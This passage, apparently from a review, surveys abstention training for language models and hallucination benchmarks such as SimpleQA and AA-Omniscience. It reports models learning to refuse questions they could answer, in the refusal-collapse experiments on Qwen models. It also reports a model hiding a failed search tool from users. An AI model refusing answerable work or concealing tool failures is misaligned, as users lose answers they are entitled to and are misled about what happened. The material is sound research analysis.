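Gao and colleagues saw a similar jump in abstentions within the first steps of training Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions with TruthRL's reward. Accuracy fell at the same time, and with the smallest batch size the model soon abstained on every question. When all the samples for a question are abstentions, they get the same reward, so GRPO provides no training signal. The researchers attribute the jump to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these groups outnumber the others that affect abstention, and each of them makes abstaining more likely.

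The KARL method sets the reward for abstaining according to whether any answer in the sampled group is correct. If at least one is, abstaining is penalised as heavily as a wrong answer. If none is, abstaining earns a reward of 1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use a plain reward for correctness, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to withhold them. When all of the questions in that stage used the plain reward, the model stopped abstaining entirely and never started again.

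| Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39% | 55% | 6% |
| Correctness reward | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| TruthRL's reward | 35% | 12% | 54% |
| KARL | 43% | 17% | 41% |

KARL produces more right answers than TruthRL's reward does here, but also more wrong ones. It scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.5 times the credit for a right one, and lower if the penalty is larger. Both increases are a predictable result of KARL's reward. Suppose a model samples eight answers to a question it gets right 10% of the time. At least one answer is right in 57% of groups, and in those groups KARL penalises abstaining, even though the model would answer the question wrongly 90% of the time.

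*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same information in a more graded way. It adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of every abstention, where p is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. This term is 1 when all attempts fail, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. TIAR adds it after GRPO has compared the rewards, because changing the reward itself would shift the group average and weaken the signal from rare correct answers.

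TIAR's gains over TruthRL's reward are small. It had a higher F1 on 17 of 31 datasets, barely more than half, and the result comes from a single training run. F1 here combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its abstentions that are justified. The claim that TIAR does best in five of six categories is true only if it counts every category where TIAR led or tied on at least one of the two models.

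*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) asks the model to say what is missing when a question is unanswerable for everyone. On such a question, the model gets a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing. On an answerable question, it gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for refusing.

| Qwen2.5 3B | Answerable: right | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: gap explained |
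|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49% | 19% | 9% | 1% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57% | 20% | 68% | 55% |
| No penalty for refusing answerable questions | 46% | 36% | 82% | 64% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 68% | 1% | 4% | 3% |

Liang and colleagues' claim that the gains do not sacrifice performance on answerable questions is true only relative to the untrained model. The last row shows that the same training without unanswerable questions would have produced accuracy ten points higher and almost no false refusals. The explanations are still useful, since a user who learns what is missing can supply it.

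### How refusals can take over

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give a mathematical account of how training with an error penalty can end in total refusal. They treat the decision to answer as a gate. The model answers with probability s = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is a logit that starts at v_0. For a question with a chance q of a right answer, training pushes v by

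s(1 − s) · [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v_0)]

The bracket contains the expected score for answering and the KL anchor term, which has weight β. The factor in front multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. The reward and the anchor therefore both weaken as the model refuses more often.

This wouldn't matter if every question had its own gate. The two forces would still balance in the right place, and with a weak anchor the model would end up following Chow's rule. In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, collapse needs three conditions:

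- Answering every question loses points on average, because the average chance of being right is below the threshold.
- The gates for different questions all depend on the same internal signal, whose range is limited, so that closing the gate for one question tends to close it for others.
- Abstaining is a separate action that the model can choose during training.

In their simulation, a model has a 90% chance of answering half of the questions correctly and a 20% chance on the rest. λ is 4.5, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%. Answering an easy question gains 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy is to answer only the easy half, but the hard questions push the shared part of the gate down over seven times as hard as the easy ones push it up, so the model starts to refuse both.

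The average training reward rises towards zero as the model learns to refuse every question, because refusing everything scores 0 and answering everything scores about −1.5 per question. After t units of training, the remaining gap is roughly proportional to 1/t. A developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

The KL anchor is supposed to prevent such drift, but it penalizes total refusal only slightly. If the model initially answers 88% of the time, the divergence at total refusal is log(1/0.12), or about 2.1. Multiplying this by a typical β of at most 0.05 gives a penalty of about 0.1, far less than the points lost for wrong answers. A KL penalty computed in the opposite direction would grow without limit as the model approaches total refusal, so the model would keep answering some questions, but standard training doesn't use it. The theory does predict that the model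 eventually recovers, but the delay can be extremely long.

### GRPO treats every penalty as 1

A further problem arises when answers become so rare that a group of G samples contains at most one. Suppose one sample earns r and the other G − 1 abstain and earn 0. The group's mean is r/G and its standard deviation is |r| · √(G − 1)/G, so the advantage of the single answer is

(r − r/G) / (|r| · √(G − 1)/G) = ±√(G − 1)

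The size of r cancels out. With eight samples, a right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and a wrong one has an advantage of −2.65, whether the developer set λ to 1, 3 or 9. The effective penalty is therefore 1, which moves the confidence threshold for answering to 50%. With λ = 3, GRPO trains the model to answer questions it has a 60% chance of getting right, although each such answer loses 0.6 points on average under the intended rule.

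When answers are more common, the intended penalty still counts and pushes the model toward abstaining. For questions between the two thresholds, the model settles at an answer rate of roughly 1/G, where G is the number of samples in each group. The common remedy of discarding groups in which every sample abstains doesn't change the expected push for the same number of samples.

### Moving the threshold out of training

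Che and colleagues propose to remove abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c, and its reward is

α · y + 1 − (y − c)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is a proper scoring rule, so it favours honest confidence. The weight α has to be greater than 1. RLCR, from Damani and colleagues, amounts to α = 1, which leaves no incentive to improve an answer that is certainly wrong and has a stated confidence of zero.

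The software compares c with λ/(1 + λ) only when the model is in use, and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if c is lower. The same trained model can therefore serve users with different thresholds, such as 50% and 75%. In the simulation with λ = 4.5, the model used this way answered 44% of questions, close to the ideal 47%, while the model trained to abstain answered none.

### Tests on two Qwen models

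Che and colleagues also tested the prediction in three runs that trained all the weights of Qwen2.5 1.5B on trivia. They mixed easy and hard questions so that answering everything would lose points, and made the model's first token a choice between answering and refusing. To rule out GRPO's division by the standard deviation as the cause, they used an algorithm without it.

The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training set. The model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it was refusing questions it could answer. In a control run that differed only in having no reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. At the end of training, the reward gradient was zero in the collapsed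 model and the anchor's gradient was almost zero.

With the confidence report, three runs on the same mixture had the opposite result. The share of questions answered above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

A single run on Qwen2.5 7B showed the predicted recovery. Before training, when refusing was an option, this model answered only about half of the questions it could answer. Its average probability of answering collapsed by step 10, stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps, then partly recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900 and ended at 65%. When trained to report confidence instead, the model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

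These experiments show that the collapse can happen, but not how often in ordinary training. The researchers built the question mixtures to meet their first condition, used one family of models and tested only short answers. They did not test refusals in free text, where the decision has no fixed position. The proofs don't cover an ordinary language model in which answers and refusals share all their parameters, even though the experiments used such models. The analysis also leaves out GRPO's usual clipping. The software read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the repair is unproven when the model writes out its confidence.

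TruthRL did not collapse, and Che and colleagues suggest two reasons. It already uses λ = 1, so nothing changes when GRPO treats the penalty as 1, and its training questions may be easy enough that answering them all doesn't lose points. Other results fit the second explanation. Before training, Llama got about 41% of its attempts on NaturalQuestions right, below the 50% threshold. When trained on that dataset with TruthRL's reward, it learned to refuse every question in one of Gao and colleagues' settings. In the medical test, Granite's initial accuracy was 47%, and it answered most questions when the threshold was 37.5% but refused most when it was 50%. Qwen3 4B started at 68%, above every threshold in the table, and never collapsed.

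### Signals behind the choice to answer

Models often carry some information about whether a question is answerable even when they answer it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters just before they wrote their first token. It measured how far the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer exceeded the highest logit among tokens that begin a phrase such as "Don't know". The sign of this margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

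The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering 27% of them. To find out why, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the model and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. About 5% of components mattered. Those labelled as promoting an answer tended to act in earlier layers, while those labelled as promoting abstention acted later and often too weakly to reverse the decision. Even with the abstention components' outputs multiplied by as much as 1,000, the model still answered some unanswerable questions.

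This explanation is incomplete, because switching off the components that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more often. 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering, and 3.4% flipped the other way. These components seem to help the model tell the two sorts of question apart as well as push it to answer.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small network to decide from these components' signals whether the model should answer. The network made the right choice 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the margin alone, and reduced wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13% of answerable questions. The same number of randomly chosen components gave no real improvement, so the selection mattered. However, HaMI, an earlier detector that reads the model's full activations, came close at 79%. The method needs access to the model's internals. It also addresses only questions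 that lack an answer or the necessary information, so it doesn't show that a model can recognise an ordinary fact it never learned.

### What withheld answers cost

Every method here removes some right answers along with wrong ones. Dividing the right answers lost by the wrong answers avoided gives the smallest penalty λ at which abstaining is worthwhile. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each method and similar training that doesn't teach abstention.

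| Method and test | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, Llama, no documents | 5.7 | 42.8 | 0.13 |
| TruthRL, Llama, with documents | 7.8 | 28.9 | 0.27 |
| KARL, NaturalQuestions | 13.6 | 27.0 | 0.50 |
| TruthRL's reward, NaturalQuestions | 21.4 | 32.2 | 0.66 |
| Abstain-R1, answerable questions only | 10.3 | 9.6 | 1.07 |
| R-Tuning, science questions | 67.3 | 20.5 | 3.28 |

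For the first four rows, abstaining is worthwhile even if an error does less harm than a right answer does good. Abstain-R1 roughly breaks even at λ = 1 on answerable questions, and its benefit comes from declining unanswerable ones. R-Tuning's refusals on science questions are worthwhile only if one error is worse than losing about 3.3 right answers.

The right penalty also differs between users. Someone who can check a suggested book title in seconds loses little from a bad guess and may gain from a good one. In medicine, a wrong answer can do serious harm, but so can abstaining, and Pan and colleagues warn that a model might withhold life-saving knowledge. A model trained to abstain at one threshold applies it in both cases, and users can't tell from "I don't know" whether the model had a 5% or a 45% chance of being right.

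## Hallucination rates in deployed models

Most of the experiments so far used small open models. The models that most people use come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which do not publish their full training methods. On public tests, these companies' best models now give fewer wrong answers than their best models did a year or two ago, but published comparisons seldom show which method caused the improvement.

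In the SimpleQA comparison that Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI published in September 2025, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the questions. This left it with two percentage points fewer right answers than the older o4-mini and 49 points fewer wrong ones. It scores higher than o4-mini if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.04 of the credit for a right one. If o4-mini had withheld half of its answers at random, it would have lost about 12 points of right answers instead of two.

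Both are "mini" models that reason before they answer, so neither size nor reasoning is an obvious explanation. OpenAI's post doesn't state what changed in training or whether the models could search the web, though accuracy this low suggests they couldn't.

### How SimpleQA treats abstention

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built the SimpleQA test. Each question, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010, has one short answer that should not change over time. Two people had to reach the same answer independently. To make the test hard, the question writers looked at four answers from OpenAI models and kept a question only if at least one was wrong. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

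A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Hedging doesn't help, because an answer that names the right footballer and adds that another may have scored counts as incorrect. The paper reports the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempts that are correct, then combines the two in an F-score, which simplifies to

F = 2 × right answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

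A guess raises a model's F-score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For example, a model with an F-score of 30% gains on average by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 15%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead.

### AA-Omniscience and its denominator

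Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, adopted such a penalty in *AA-Omniscience*. Their benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Software running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty. Models answer without tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

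If c answers are correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains on a questions, the two main scores are

Omniscience Index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. The hallucination rate, unlike an ordinary error rate, leaves right answers out of the denominator. The table applies both formulas to the two invented models from the first section. Model A got 40 questions right and 60 wrong, while model B got 38 right, got 20 wrong, and abstained on 42.

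| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempts | 60% | 34% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 100% | 32% |
| Omniscience Index | −20 | 18 |

Model A's hallucination rate is 100% because it never abstains. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong one would also score 100%. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page in September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a small model that presumably knows few of the answers and declines to answer almost every question.

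TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for that model. This rate covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis listed the model's accuracy as 54%, so it answered about 42% of all questions wrongly.

### Results from November 2025 to October 2026

Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy, the index and the hallucination rate. Any two of these determine the remaining columns in the table below. The November 2025 figures come from Jackson and colleagues, and the later ones from successive versions of the company's results page. No model had access to tools. Brackets show the reasoning setting where the source names one.

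| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Spring 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 33 |
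| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Sept 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| *Revised questions (v1.1):* | | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Oct 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Oct 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, right answers rose by 31 points and wrong answers fell by seven, so most of the extra right answers replaced abstentions and partial answers. The hallucination rate still rose from 49% to 73%, because Fable 5.1 guesses on most of the questions it can't answer. That rate alone would suggest that Anthropic's models had become less reliable.

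Google's models improved differently, mostly by replacing wrong answers with abstentions, much as gpt-5-thinking-mini did. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 on the index in November 2025 and was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4. That implies it answered about 53% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same accuracy but answered only 22% incorrectly.

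GPT-6 Astra (high) led the September table with an index of 44. It was outside the top three for accuracy, so it got at most 65% right and at most 21% wrong.

The last two rows are not comparable with the others, because Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy. On v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon's share of right answers was about nine points lower than Fable 5.1's, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points lower. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its index score wasn't among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly.

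Newer models don't always make fewer errors. GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 37% of the questions, more than Claude 4.1 Opus did. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than the earlier Fable 5.

### Figures in system cards

Developers also publish their own results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. OpenAI's recent cards measure errors in chatbot answers, which can contain many claims. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, a grading model with web access looks for errors in answers to three sets of prompts:

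- requests for factual information that are typical of ChatGPT conversations
- conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model
- difficult medical, legal and financial questions

GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% fewer on the others.

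OpenAI measures both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one error, and the second is naturally much higher, because the risk of an error builds up over a long answer. Aigazine reported both rates from an earlier OpenAI card:

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
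| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Errors rose, then fell. *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's. These rates also can't be combined with the earlier figures, because the two sources cover different versions of GPT-5.

Neither rate measures whether answers became less informative. In the August card's separate health tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers on the main set were about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's, though they scored higher. If its answers to the hallucination prompts were also shorter, that alone could explain part of the drop in responses with an error.

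OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer factual errors for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only on conversations that users had flagged. This test favours new models because earlier models had already failed on these prompts. A new model that makes just as many errors overall, but on different prompts, would still look better. This bias can't explain all of the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, which was about as large on the two test sets that OpenAI didn't build from flagged errors.

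Anthropic reports abstentions separately, which makes its figures easier to interpret. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results without search or other tools. The model got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience. On ECLeKTic, whose questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, it was wrong on 12.1% of questions and unsure on 55.2%, which leaves about 33% right. Its error rate on that test is 27% if only attempted questions are counted, or 18% by the AA-Omniscience formula.

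### Size, reasoning, search and training

The 2024 SimpleQA results from Wei and colleagues partly separate the effects of model size and reasoning. They cover OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, and its GPT-4o models, which do not.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% |
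| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |

GPT-4o's rate of wrong answers was about 30 points lower than GPT-4o-mini's, entirely because it answered more questions correctly. One would expect this from a larger model that has stored more facts. Among open models, Jackson and colleagues also found that larger models were more accurate, but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Size seems to affect a model's store of facts more than its tendency to abstain when it lacks the answer.

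The o1-mini model answered about as many questions correctly as GPT-4o-mini but abstained far more often. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that reasoning may help a model recognise when it doesn't know an answer. But o4-mini also reasons, and it abstained on only 1% of questions, so reasoning can't be enough. o1-mini and o4-mini also differ in training.

Comparing reasoning settings within a single model gives cleaner evidence, and in these comparisons more reasoning made little difference. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at its "high" setting and 43 at "xhigh". Fable 5.1's accuracy was 66% at "xhigh" and 67% at "max". All of these settings use a lot of reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of adding reasoning to a model that uses none. OpenAI found that Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol was especially large at very low reasoning settings, which suggests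 that longer reasoning isn't the main cause of the improvement.

Web search can't explain the gains on AA-Omniscience, where models have no tools, but it probably matters a great deal in everyday use. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools improved accuracy in Google's tests. On SimpleQA, search lets models look up answers instead of recalling them, since Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 answers. Search may be how some models reach the near-perfect SimpleQA scores that Kalai and colleagues mention.

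A model with search can also mislead users in a new way, by answering as though the tool had worked when it failed. OpenAI tested this by giving models a task that needed search while the tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol omitted the problem from its answer ten times as often as Astra did.

The remaining explanation is training. Rewarding abstention, as described in the previous section, would produce the pattern seen in gpt-5-thinking-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where accuracy stays level and abstentions replace errors. Better instruction following could also produce it, at least on AA-Omniscience, where the prompt includes an instruction to admit ignorance. OpenAI describes its data sources and filtering in the training sections of its GPT-5.6 and Astra cards. For Astra, it also describes reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason and recognise mistakes. It does not name a method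 aimed at factuality in either section.

### What outsiders cannot work out

To measure the effect of factuality training, a developer would have to train the same base model with and without it and test both under the same conditions. None of the comparisons above does this. Each new model may differ from the last in size, data, reasoning and post-training all at once, so an outsider can rule out some explanations but can't tell how much each of the others contributed.

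Outsiders also can't tell how often a chatbot misleads its users in practice. OpenAI warns that its prompt sets are deliberately difficult and that error rates on them don't reflect ordinary use. A score listed under one model's name may include another model's answers. The Fable 5.1 entries on AA-Omniscience are labeled "default fallback", which presumably means that another Claude model answers when Fable 5.1 declines for safety reasons.

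Memorised test questions are less of a concern on AA-Omniscience than on SimpleQA, because Artificial Analysis keeps most of the AA-Omniscience questions private, while all of SimpleQA's have been public since 2024. Across 86 models, AA-Omniscience index scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there is no sign that developers have trained on the public set.

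Good results on short questions may not carry over to long answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) proposes testing this by asking a model the same five questions separately and then together in one longer request. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience contain only separate questions, so they would not detect the error if a model gave the right year of birth when asked for it but the wrong one in a biography.
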